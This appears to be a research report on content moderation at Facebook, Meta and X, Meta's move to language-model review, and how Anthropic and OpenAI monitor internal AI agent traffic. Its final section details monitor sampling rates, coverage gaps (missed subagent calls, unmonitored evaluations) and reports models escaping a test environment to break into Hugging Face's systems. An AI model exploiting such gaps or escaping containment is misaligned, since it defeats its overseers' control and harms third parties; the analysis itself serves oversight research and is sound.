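Moderation also fell short in widely spoken languages. Facebook's investigators found that one member of a Hindu nationalist organisation in India had generated more than 30 million views. They wrote that the software never flagged much of the organisation's content because it lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. Facebook had India in its top priority tier for elections at the time, so a high priority did not guarantee that a country had the tools needed for review.

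In Arabic, the company's third most common language, wrongful removals were as much of a problem as missed harmful posts. Most of the Arabic moderators were Moroccan and struggled with other dialects. One internal report found that moderators wrongly flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. Facebook also found that nearly half of the Arabic takedowns users appealed were wrong. Cutting appeals would therefore do the most damage in languages where the first decision is least reliable.

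The language gaps are the best evidence in Facebook's record that a shortage of human attention can limit review separately from budget. By December 2020 a programme to place language experts had succeeded in only six of ten countries in its second-highest tier and in none of the countries in the tier below. But Facebook had also chosen to spend little in some places for years. A company of its size could have found more people to review posts in Sinhala, but APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that it had only two during the anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka in 2018.

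New America's *Meta's Missteps* (2023) quotes a 2021 slideshow in which staff acknowledged that a lack of classifiers and human support made most of their safety systems much less effective outside the United States. A single worldwide prevalence figure does not show this difference. If 99% of views come from countries where prevalence is 0.05% and 1% come from a country where it is 0.5%, the worldwide figure is 0.0545%, which rounds to 0.05%.

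### When the reviewers went home in 2020

Facebook abruptly lost much of its human review in March 2020 because of the pandemic, not its budget. Contractors who normally reviewed the worst material could not do so from home. The episode is a clearer test of what reviewers contribute than a planned cut, because a company can aim a planned cut at the work it thinks least useful.

Enforcement then rose where software could do the work but fell in the categories where Facebook relied most on people. Between the first and second quarters, its actions against hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, while it removed fewer posts about suicide and self-injury and fewer involving child nudity and sexual exploitation. *Facebook Censors 7 Million COVID Posts in Second Quarter*, published in the Daily Citizen by the campaign group Focus on the Family, repeats these figures from Facebook's own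 report.

Removals are an imperfect measure of harm, because they also depend on how much people post. Facebook estimated that violating content in each of the two weaker categories made up less than 0.05% of views. Australia's online safety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, reported a 600% rise in illegal and harmful content on Facebook and Instagram during the pandemic, but people were also spending far more time online.

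Facebook kept part of the emergency arrangement long afterwards. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* found in 2023 that Facebook was still telling users it would not review their reports because of high volumes. Meta chose which reports to skip based on how serious the threat seemed and how widely the post might spread. It would not disclose how many it skipped.

At least some of the skipped reports were correct. The Axios reporter had flagged several abusive comments, and Meta left them all up, in some cases without review. After the reporter took them to Meta's press office, the company removed all but three. One user's experience is too little evidence to tell how common this was, but Meta could find out by having people read a random sample of the reports it skips.

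### The cuts of 2022 to 2024

Meta cut 11,000 jobs, 13% of its staff, in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 cuts in March 2023. Its safety spending fell from about $6 billion in 2022 to about $5 billion in 2023. Because Meta gave only rounded figures, the real fall could have been between almost nothing and almost $2 billion.

Meta told the Senate that it still had about 40,000 people working on safety and that the restructuring had not weakened its commitment to protecting children. Inman Grant told Axios that the company had cut members of its global trust and safety team (the staff who write and enforce its rules), including the head for her region. Outside contractors did much of Meta's reviewing, so neither the layoffs nor the 40,000 total measures how many hours of review it was buying.

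House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2023) cited press reports that technology companies including Google, Meta and Amazon had laid off more than 104,000 people in a year, and that the layoffs had affected teams working on misinformation and hate speech.

The sharpest change came at Twitter, later renamed X, after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. That December, the company dissolved its outside advisory council on trust and safety. The Australian regulator, eSafety, then formally questioned the company and published its answers. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* found that the company had become slower to respond to users' reports of hate over the same period and had reinstated thousands of banned accounts, including some banned for hate. The workload had not shrunk, since X Corp.'s *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino* (2024) gives an average of 238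 million daily users in 2022 and 245 million in 2023.

Campaign groups reported more abuse afterwards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that the use of slurs for gay men rose 58% and for transgender people 62%, according to APC. Daily users grew only 3%, so user growth can't explain much of the increase. But a count of slurs includes posts that quote or condemn them, and it doesn't measure how many people saw each post. Amnesty International and two partner groups surveyed LGBTQ activists and organisations, most of whom reported more abuse, though people who have suffered abuse may be more likely to answer such a survey.

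Musk maintained that hate speech had declined. X also stepped up enforcement against child exploitation. By its own count, it suspended more than 12 million accounts for breaking its rules on this in 2023, well above the 2022 figure (The Washington Times, 2024). In January 2024, X announced that it would hire 100 moderators in Texas, mainly to work on the same problem.

#### Cuts for cost and cuts for policy

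A platform may cut review to save money, keeping its rules but paying for fewer hours to enforce them, or because it has decided to allow more content. X did both within months, as Musk laid off staff while describing much of moderation as censorship. Even if the company had kept all of its moderators, the returning accounts would probably still have increased hateful posts. The slower response to reports is the effect most likely to have come from the staff cuts, although the returning accounts may also have generated more reports for the remaining staff.

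Other cases are easier to classify as matters of cost or policy. Facebook's 2019 notes concern cost, since they propose fewer reviews under the same rules. YouTube changed its policy in June 2023, when it decided to stop removing false claims about past US elections. Meta also changed its policy in 2025, when it decided to end some proactive moderation. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Mark Zuckerberg justified that decision largely by the number of mistaken removals.

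A policy change can also make a platform's published figures look better. Suppose 1,000 of every million views are of posts that break the hate speech rules, a prevalence of 0.10%. If the platform rewrites the rules so that 400 of those views no longer count, prevalence falls to 0.06%, even though users see the same posts as before.

### Which checks went first

When Facebook saved money on review, it cut human review first. It limited review of user reports while investing in classifiers, and no source describes it reducing the share of posts that software scanned. Within human review, it looked for savings first in appeals, posts that few people had seen, and user reports that rarely led to action. Review in smaller languages had often been limited from the start, so there was less to cut.

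These checks all have a low yield, and when a company stops reading a user's report or an appeal, it also loses the record that would have shown its mistake. Naito's point that institutions respond to the errors they observe applies here, as does Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding only what an employer can measure. New America found several Meta employees complaining that the company favoured problems it could quantify. One data scientist, Sophie Zhang, had been tracking government-backed influence campaigns on top of her normal job. When she asked for more support, managers told her the company could not spare the resources.

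The evidence that cost pressure led to cuts is therefore stronger for particular kinds of review than for safety spending as a whole. Facebook staff wrote both cost-control notes between 2018 and October 2019, while the company's safety workforce grew from 20,000 to over 35,000. A company can increase its safety spending every year and still give less attention to people who report abuse.

### What data would settle whether harm rose

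After 2022, X cut staff and the amount of harmful content on the platform changed, but so did its rules, users and owner. To isolate the effect of the cuts, researchers would need to measure harm before and after them using the same definition. A platform could produce this measure by having people label a random sample of content views under the old rules, even after it adopts new ones.

The sample would have to be large, because harmful views are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p1 to p2 with the usual 5% significance test, each period needs about

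n = 7.84 × (p1 + p2) / (p2 − p1)²

views when both rates are small. If prevalence doubled from 0.05% to 0.10%, about 47,000 views in each period would be enough to detect it. At a minute per view and $20 an hour, labelling them would cost about $16,000. Detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.06% would take about 860,000 views and $290,000. Checking for a doubling in each of 70 languages would cost about $1.1 million per period, or roughly 0.02% of what Meta spent on safety in 2023.

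Even a clear rise could have another cause, such as a war or an election. Researchers could compare languages or types of harm that lost reviewers with others that did not. If prevalence rose from 0.05% to 0.09% where the platform cut reviewers and from 0.05% to 0.06% elsewhere, the best estimate of the cut's effect would be the difference between the two rises, 0.03 percentage points. This works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, so researchers would need several earlier measurements and the number of review hours for each language. Meta told the Senate that it does not break down its safety budget or staff numbers even for child exploitation.

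A randomised experiment would not need that assumption. Jiménez-Durán's Twitter study showed that even an outsider can run one. A platform could go further by having reviewers read a random tenth of the reports it now closes unread. The violations they found would let the platform estimate directly how many it was missing among the rest. If it removed only a random subset of those violations, it could also measure how many further views each removal prevented.

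## Whether AI models can replace human reviewers without loss

In 2019 Facebook planned to cut review costs by leaving more reports unread. Since 2025 its parent company, Meta, has been giving language models a growing share of the posts that people used to read. If the models judge these posts as well as people do, Meta can stop paying people to review them without losing oversight, and cost pressure would be much less of a worry.

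### Meta's move to language models

In January 2025 Meta began to rely more on users' reports to find less severe violations, though it kept searching for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the change to mistaken removals. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. According to Fortune (2025), Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, was more worried by the greater reliance on users' reports than by the end of fact-checking announced the same week, because Meta would now wait for a report before acting on self-harm, bullying or harassment.

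By May 2025, Meta was using language models to take posts out of human reviewers' queues when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rules. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that a newer model had outperformed both its existing software and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Meta planned to move to such models over the next few years and use less human review.

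Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors to enforce its rules. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of them. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta said its new AI systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages.

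The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that people inside the company told the Financial Times the main purpose of this shift was to help pay for AI. Meta denies this and says that the models do better work. But it was trying to cut costs at the time. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta confirmed a year-long reorganisation focused partly on cost-cutting, in which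 it considered shrinking some teams by up to 60%. It laid off 10% of its workforce in May and dropped plans for a second round. APC puts the May cuts at 8,000 people, including members of safety teams.

The Financial Times put the expected saving from automated review at billions of dollars a year. A saving of $2 billion would cover only 1.5% of the $130 billion or more that Meta reportedly plans to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, but it would equal 40% of what the company spent on all its safety work in 2023. Like the hate speech savings of 2019, it would matter far more to the review teams than to the company's finances.

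### What Meta's figures can show

Meta's main evidence is two averages from its own tests. The company said its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and find 10% more real violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts and are wrong about 100 of them. A model that matched Meta's averages would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, which would raise precision from 90% to 91.9%. This is encouraging, because a company can't get both more correct removals and fewer wrong ones just by moving a threshold. If Meta measured both changes on the same posts, the models are better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

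The result depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only if it consistently beats current methods. If the 13% figure comes from such a test, it probably means that the models disagree with experienced reviewers less often than ordinary reviewers do. Many ordinary reviewers are contractors working through long queues. A model that outperforms them is good enough to replace them, but it isn't necessarily as good as a reviewer with more time and training.

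Even careful people disagree about which posts are harmful. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers separately labelled posts from Bluesky, a smaller social network, as safe or unsafe. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

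Their score was 0.813, which researchers usually consider high. If half the posts were unsafe, that score would mean they disagreed on about 9% of posts. In the example above, the model cut the share of wrong removals by only about two percentage points, and a gain that small could depend on whose judgment Meta treated as correct.

Meta also reports how often removals on its live service are correct. In the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. By the end of June 2026, the figures were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Instagram's improvement fits the company's account of its models, and neither platform's figures suggest that wrong removals got worse overall.

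But precision can also improve when a company looks for fewer violations. After January 2025, Meta halved its mistakes in the United States, partly by switching off error-prone systems and requiring more certainty before removing a post. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that the numbers look better partly because Meta is looking for fewer violations. Over the same months, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and Meta attributed part of the rise to its work on reducing mistakes. Most other categories barely changed, so the stricter standard seems to have done little harm, at least in the first quarter.

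A small percentage of wrong removals can still be a very large number of posts. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that Meta counted over 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than 570,000 a day in total.

### What staff accounts can show

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". They described "skeleton teams" trying to moderate Meta's platforms, and software that removed legitimate posts because it missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Users whose posts Meta had wrongly removed found it harder to get help. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and learned that they no longer existed.

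Summaries of the Guardian's report differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. A team of 30 would have 20 or 15 people left by the first account and 15 or 10 by the second.

Employees know whether a team still exists and whether anyone answers when they pass on a difficult appeal. They are less able to judge whether the average error rate has risen, because they mostly see the cases that went wrong. Some may also fear for their jobs. If a company makes a million decisions a day and its errors fall from 100,000 to 87,000, the remaining staff will still see a steady stream of bad decisions and have fewer colleagues to help correct them. Meta's averages and its employees' complaints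 can therefore both be accurate.

The same caution applies to counts by outside groups. Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose sixfold, but this may partly reflect elections or more people knowing where to report a takedown. The group's cases are also a tiny fraction of the accounts Meta acts on. They are a reason to investigate, particularly since many of the restrictions came during important political events, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Meta denies any political bias.

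The complaint about appeals is the most serious, because an appeal is how a company finds out that it removed a post wrongly. Meta says that users can still appeal and that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but it doesn't promise this for ordinary posts. If one model removes a post and a similar model reviews the appeal, the second decision may repeat the first. If each model wrongly removes 10% of harmless posts, 1% of harmless posts would stay down after an appeal if the models' errors were independent, but 10% would if the errors were identical.

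### Accuracy and cost in other studies

Independent comparisons are less favourable to the models, though the models they tested are now old. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared professional reviewers with GPT, Gemini and Llama models on videos in several languages. It comes from Zefr, a company that sells services to help advertisers keep their ads away from unsuitable content. The reviewers were more accurate than the models, especially on complex or nuanced cases. The models made false associations and had trouble with some languages. Small models did about as well as large ones and cost much less.

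*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, along with older classifiers. GPT-5.1 could find most of the hate speech only by flagging many posts that weren't hateful. In every language tested, fully automated moderation would have either removed large amounts of harmless content or left up much of the hate speech. Most of the false alarms were crude or aggressive posts that didn't target a protected group. On average, such posts made up 38% of the tweets that the systems scored in the top 0.5% for hate.

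The systems were much better at ranking posts, so the study recommends using them to decide which posts reviewers should read first. In a simulation of this approach, the reviewer numbers that platforms report were too small to moderate most hate speech. A larger team guided by AI could prevent most user engagement with hate speech, at a cost below the maximum fines under British and German law. Newer models may well have better precision than GPT-5.1, but the study shows that even a model too inaccurate to replace reviewers can make each of them far more useful.

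Models are much cheaper than human reviewers. At the rates used earlier, one minute of a reviewer's time costs 33 cents, around 1,600 times as much as a verdict from a small safety model. A model that cost 100 times more than the small one would still be far cheaper than the reviewer.

A company therefore has to decide when a human review is worth 33 cents. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) studies this choice with a baseline in which a review costs 64% as much as a wrong decision, and it also tries ratios from 40% to 90%. If reviewers were always right, the baseline would justify a review only when the model was more than 64% likely to be wrong. But if a mistake cost $100 and a review 33 cents, a review would be justified whenever the chance of error exceeded about 0.33%.

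The number of reviewers a company needs depends heavily on the cost it assigns to a mistake, and a company that counts only its own losses will employ too few.

### How an average can improve while one language gets worse

Suppose a platform makes 900,000 review decisions a day in English and 100,000 in a less widely spoken language. Its human reviewers are wrong 10% of the time in both. The platform replaces them with a model that is more accurate than they are in English but less accurate in the other language.

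| Language | Decisions a day | Reviewers' errors | Model's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 900,000 | 90,000 (10%) | 72,000 (8%) |
| Smaller language | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 15,000 (15%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 87,000 (8.7%) |

Total errors fall by 13%, the same as Meta's figure, while errors in the smaller language rise by half. The model could be wrong in 28% of the smaller language's cases before the average stopped improving. Meta's statement doesn't show that this has happened, but its average would look the same if it had, and employees' complaints about languages other than English are a reason to check. The claim that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online doesn't rule this out, because it concerns coverage and includes no error rates.

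The platform could keep its reviewers only for the smaller language. At one minute per decision, this would cost about $33,000 a day and prevent 5,000 errors, or $6.67 per error. The platform would still save 90% of its original spending on review. The decision again depends on whether the platform thinks a wrongly removed post, or a threat left up, costs it more than $6.67.

#### Errors that come all at once

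An average also hides how errors are spread over time. Thousands of reviewers misunderstand different posts in different ways, but a single model that misreads a phrase will misread it everywhere. If n decisions each have a chance p of being wrong, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two errors, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√( n·p·(1 − p)·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ) )

A million decisions a day with a 10% error rate produce 100,000 errors on average. If errors are independent, the standard deviation is 300, so a bad day (two standard deviations above average) has 100,600 errors. If the correlation between errors is 0.01, the standard deviation is 30,000 and a bad day has 160,000.

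Human reviewers share errors too, because they work from the same rules and often have the same training. The Moroccan moderators who struggled with other Arabic dialects are an example. A model's error is also easier to fix once someone notices it, since correcting one model is quicker than retraining 10,000 people. The damage it does therefore depends on how fast the company notices. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of wrong removals, but only for "a very brief period".

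#### Harms too rare to affect the average

Suppose a new kind of scam accounts for one decision in 1,000, and reviewers catch half of the cases while the model catches none. Replacing the reviewers with the model would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate, much less than the 1.3-point fall in the example above. A company that looks only at the average would approve the model even though it misses every case of the new scam.

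Meta argues that models do best on fast-changing harms. It says that one of its systems stops 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details, none of which any review team had caught before. Another detected a stolen account because someone had signed in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile, steps that look harmless one at a time. These are good examples of software finding things that people miss, but Meta chose them from its successes. They don't show how often the same systems miss a scam that a person would have recognised.

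### What happens when people stop labelling

A reviewer's decision on a case also becomes a label that a company can use to train a model or check the model's work. Meta trained its moderation models partly on past decisions by human reviewers in appeals. If people handle only a tenth of some kinds of content, Meta will collect far fewer of these labels.

The labels will also come from a less useful selection of posts. A company that sends people only its model's low-confidence decisions never learns about the confident ones that were wrong. It most needs to see those errors, and a model retrained on its own confident decisions will tend to repeat them. Meta says its staff will continue to train and evaluate the models. To do that well, they need to read a random selection of the decisions the models made alone. If models made 900,000 decisions a day, reading 1% of them at a minute each would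 take 150 hours and cost $3,000.

Human labels matter even more for measuring prevalence, which Meta estimates from labelled samples of content. In March 2026, Meta said it had begun using AI to help with this measurement and that the change would affect its next reports. In the next report, it credited language models with cutting the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%.

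The models may well have done so. But if the AI that measured prevalence tended to overlook the same posts as the AI that removed them, part of the measured fall could be false. If both missed the same posts, and those posts made up about 30% of violating views, that could account for the whole drop without any change in what users saw. Human reviewers could settle the question by labelling a random sample of views from the same months.

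Changes in how people label samples can also affect measured prevalence. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training and procedures for the people labelling samples. Better training had already raised a measured figure on Facebook in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). To compare the periods before and after a switch to AI, Meta would have to keep the same labelling method or relabel the old samples.

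### A test that would settle it

Meta could find out cheaply whether its models are worse than its reviewers in any language. For each language, it would take a random sample of posts waiting for review and give every post to both the model and an ordinary reviewer working at normal speed. Two experienced speakers of the language would then judge the post without knowing what either had decided. The earlier sample-size formula works only for small rates. With error rates p1 and p2 of around 10%, it becomes

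n = 7.84 × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p2 − p1)²

Detecting the rise from 10% to 15% in the example takes about 680 posts, and possibly fewer because the model and the reviewer judge the same posts. Testing 80 languages would take about 54,000 posts. With three one-minute human readings per post, the test would cost about $54,000. Even if the experienced reviewers each took five minutes per post, it would cost only about $200,000.

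Testing for missed violations takes more reading, because most posts are harmless. In the Bluesky study, 2.7% of randomly chosen posts were unsafe, so finding 680 unsafe posts would mean reading about 25,000 posts in each language. Meta could save time by reading more of the posts that its models score as risky, as long as it also reads some with low scores, which would include the violations the models miss.

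If Meta published error rates for each language and type of harm, with wrong removals and missed violations listed separately, outsiders could see where models had replaced people without loss. The models would look worse in about two of 80 languages by chance alone, so Meta would have to repeat the test in any language where they did. It could then keep reviewers only where the models really were worse.

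In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the leaders of Meta's Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the possible benefits for languages that Meta has served badly. But they urged the company to publish test results showing how its models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and offered to assess the systems independently.

Outsiders can run a rougher test without Meta's help by submitting material that clearly breaks its rules. APC reports that in 2024, investigators submitted 22 advertisements containing anti-Muslim abuse and calls for violence, in English and four Indian languages, and Meta approved 14 of them. The sample was too small to compare languages, and the test came before most of the switch to language models. Repeating the test with several hundred advertisements in each language could show whether Meta's review of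 advertisements has improved.

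## How much of their traffic AI developers monitor

Meta is deciding how much human review to keep, but AI developers never had a comparable workforce and have to decide how much checking to buy. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI's internal use of AI agents to write code, run experiments and manage computing jobs. Both companies have published figures on the offline monitors that check this work afterwards. Each company sets its own level of monitoring and pays for all of it.

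### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes two monitors for the company's internal traffic, both of which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. An output-only monitor reads what the agent writes, including its written reasoning. A full-context monitor also reads the prompt, which for an agent contains its instructions and everything that has happened in the task so far. How much traffic each monitor reads depends on the software staff use to run the agent and whether the agent is using tools such as a command line.

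| Traffic from most internal users | Monitor | Share read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output-only | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output-only | 5% |
| Exchanges containing an action, from the most common agent software | Full-context | 25% |
| Other traffic through the programming interface, with signs of tool use | Full-context | 0.2% |
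| All traffic | Full-context | A further 0.02% |
| Anything the output-only monitor flags | Full-context | All |

These rates look like a way to save computing power. Suppose an agent partway through a long task has a prompt of 100,000 tokens and writes 500 more. The output-only monitor reads 500 tokens, while the full-context monitor would read 100,500. Even at a 25% rate, the full-context monitor reads about 50 times as much text on average. Charnock, Williams and colleagues explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that reading all traffic with the best monitor is very expensive, so developers often run cheap monitors broadly and keep strong ones for riskier work.

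The 25% rate covers more than a quarter of the agents' work, because each prompt repeats the history of the task. When the monitor reads an agent's tenth action, it also reads the previous nine. Anthropic says the full-context monitor therefore covers most prompts from the most common agent software.

In most of Anthropic's tests, the monitors caught between about 70% and 100% of the harmful examples, though they did much worse on a few of the hardest. When Anthropic had the full-context monitor reason before giving a verdict, recall rose on most tests, but the share of ordinary traffic it flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%. Better detection therefore required longer monitor outputs and left the next stage with about three times as many flags to sort.

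That next stage removes 95% of the flags, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. If the full-context monitor checked ten million exchanges a week, it would flag 100,000, and the filter would leave 5,000. Several of these may come from the same transcript, but researchers would still read only a small fraction of the flagged exchanges. Anthropic doesn't publish its traffic volume, so the real fraction could be larger or smaller.

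Reading 50 transcripts a week at half an hour each takes 25 hours, less than one full-time job. Reading 500 would take about six people. A company of Anthropic's size could pay six more people, so the number is probably low because it doesn't want to take more researchers away from other work. This fits the view that expert attention is scarcer than money, although a company that valued the extra reading more could still pay for it.

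In April, this system did not cover two large areas, reinforcement learning and most evaluations. Training had its own monitors. Anthropic also logged all training runs and most evaluation runs so it could search them later, but nobody had to read the logs unless there was a reason to.

The monitoring rates barely changed over the following months, even though Anthropic adopted a better monitor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, lists the same percentages, with the newer Claude Opus 4.8 as the full-context monitor. It adds that this monitor read roughly half of all tokens from the common agent software at some point. After the security incidents of that summer, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models.

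### OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including what the agent saw, what it did and how it reasoned. The system sends the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic comes mainly from staff who run agents in custom or local setups.

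OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of coding transcripts in its first five months, according to IT Brief Australia. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for signs such as an agent coherently scheming against its users. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system.

If OpenAI's system read 30 million transcripts, about one in 30,000 produced a moderate alert. The 1,000 alerts over five months average about 46 a week, close to the 50 transcripts a week that Anthropic's researchers read, even though the two companies' automated systems read very different shares of the traffic. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because Anthropic's figure counts the transcripts its researchers choose to read, whereas OpenAI's depends on a severity threshold. OpenAI's staff may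 also have read milder alerts.

### Why the two companies' figures differ

Neither company has explained why its coverage differs from the other's, so any explanation is an inference. The published figures don't establish the most obvious one, that OpenAI spends more on monitoring, because the two companies count different things.

Anthropic samples individual exchanges and shows the monitor the task so far each time, while OpenAI reports the share of conversations it covers. If an agent takes 100 actions, then at a 25% sampling rate Anthropic's full-context monitor reads the transcript about 25 times, at half its final length on average, for a total of about 12.5 full transcripts. A monitor that ran once at the end would read one full transcript. OpenAI runs several monitors over each conversation, but three complete readings would involve only about a quarter as much text as Anthropic's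 25% sample.

If OpenAI's monitor works this way, a 100% monitoring rate can cost less than a 25% rate. An advantage of Anthropic's method is that a monitor that reads a task repeatedly can detect a problem before the task ends. Storing text that the monitor has already processed would narrow the difference in cost.

The two companies also describe different kinds of traffic. OpenAI's 99.9% refers to internal coding, while Anthropic's lowest rates apply to miscellaneous traffic through its programming interface. Overall coverage is

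coverage = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + …

where each w is one category's share of all traffic and each s is the share of that category that a monitor reads. If coding made up 60% of what OpenAI's agents did and monitors read none of the rest, 99.9% coverage of coding would amount to 60% overall. If the common agent software made up 80% of Anthropic's traffic, full-context coverage would be about 40%, and if it made up 30%, about 15%. Neither company publishes the weights.

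The activity a developer leaves out of a monitoring percentage can matter more than the percentage itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's monitors for agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. The 99.9% figure could be correct without covering the evaluations where the company's agents did the most damage. OpenAI has since required monitoring for training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

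The companies may also have different priorities. OpenAI presented near-complete coverage as a standard that other developers should adopt, and a public target can make a monitoring budget harder to cut. Anthropic instead argues in its risk update that a model which misbehaved would probably do so more than once, so a monitor that reads a sample would probably catch it eventually. This argument makes partial coverage easier to accept, but it depends on the misbehaviour happening in traffic that the monitor samples from.

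### What outsiders can check

GovAI concluded that outsiders can't judge how well either company's offline monitoring works overall from what the companies publish. It knew of no other developer that had published anything about such monitoring.

The reason is that a harmful transcript has to pass through several stages before anyone acts on it. If the stages are independent, the share of harmful transcripts that people act on is

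s·r1·r2·q

where s is coverage, r1 is the monitor's recall, r2 is the share of correct flags that survive later filters, and q is the share of the surviving cases that reviewers recognise as harmful. With s at 50%, r1 at 90%, r2 at 80% and q at 90%, people would act on 32% of harmful transcripts. A company that published only the 90% recall of its monitor would give a much better impression.

Anthropic has published a good deal about r1 but very little about r2. Its main test of the filter was the internal exercise in which four of five planted transcripts got through. With only five transcripts, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to above 99%. In the example, the share of harmful transcripts that people act on could then be anywhere from 11% to 40%. Anthropic also says it regularly changes the filters without measuring how the changes affect recall.

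OpenAI's main evidence for its monitor is that it flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently, plus others that they had missed. GovAI points out that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. A monitor that caught all the blatant misbehaviour but only half of the subtle kind could produce the same result.

GovAI therefore wants companies to report coverage for each type of deployment, the share of planted attacks that reach human reviewers, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. The planted attacks would also have to resemble real ones. Companies could report all of this without publishing private transcripts or their monitors' instructions. However, publishing exact coverage could help a model or an attacker find unmonitored traffic, so Anthropic withholds details of its coverage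 gaps from the public versions of its reports.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. It found that the documents describe monitoring fairly fully, but outsiders can't judge from them whether it is adequate. One open question is whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough, since an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in that time. Another is whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code that agents change.

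Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents don't name who has the authority to pause, restrict or reroute an agent, though someone inside each company may well have it. Oversight requires the power to act on what a monitor finds, and coverage figures don't show whether anyone has that power.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they used and monitored agents internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the monitoring systems caught many harmful acts but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

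METR's terms limit what readers can learn about each company. Any participant could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. The four companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them on safety. Its finding is good evidence that monitoring had weaknesses in early 2026, but it doesn't show which company monitored the most traffic.

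A METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors. According to Charnock and colleagues, this testing showed that the monitoring missed every call to a subagent, a helper that an agent starts to do part of its task. Anthropic had published detailed sampling rates, but nobody could have found this gap by reading them.

### What developers see of customers' traffic

Developers monitor customers mainly for a few severe harms, often in real time. For example, OpenAI runs a classifier for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity on every Astra conversation, but reviews accounts by hand only in some cases. For the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists a conversation monitor, enforcement against accounts and trust-based access as safeguards against cybersecurity risks.

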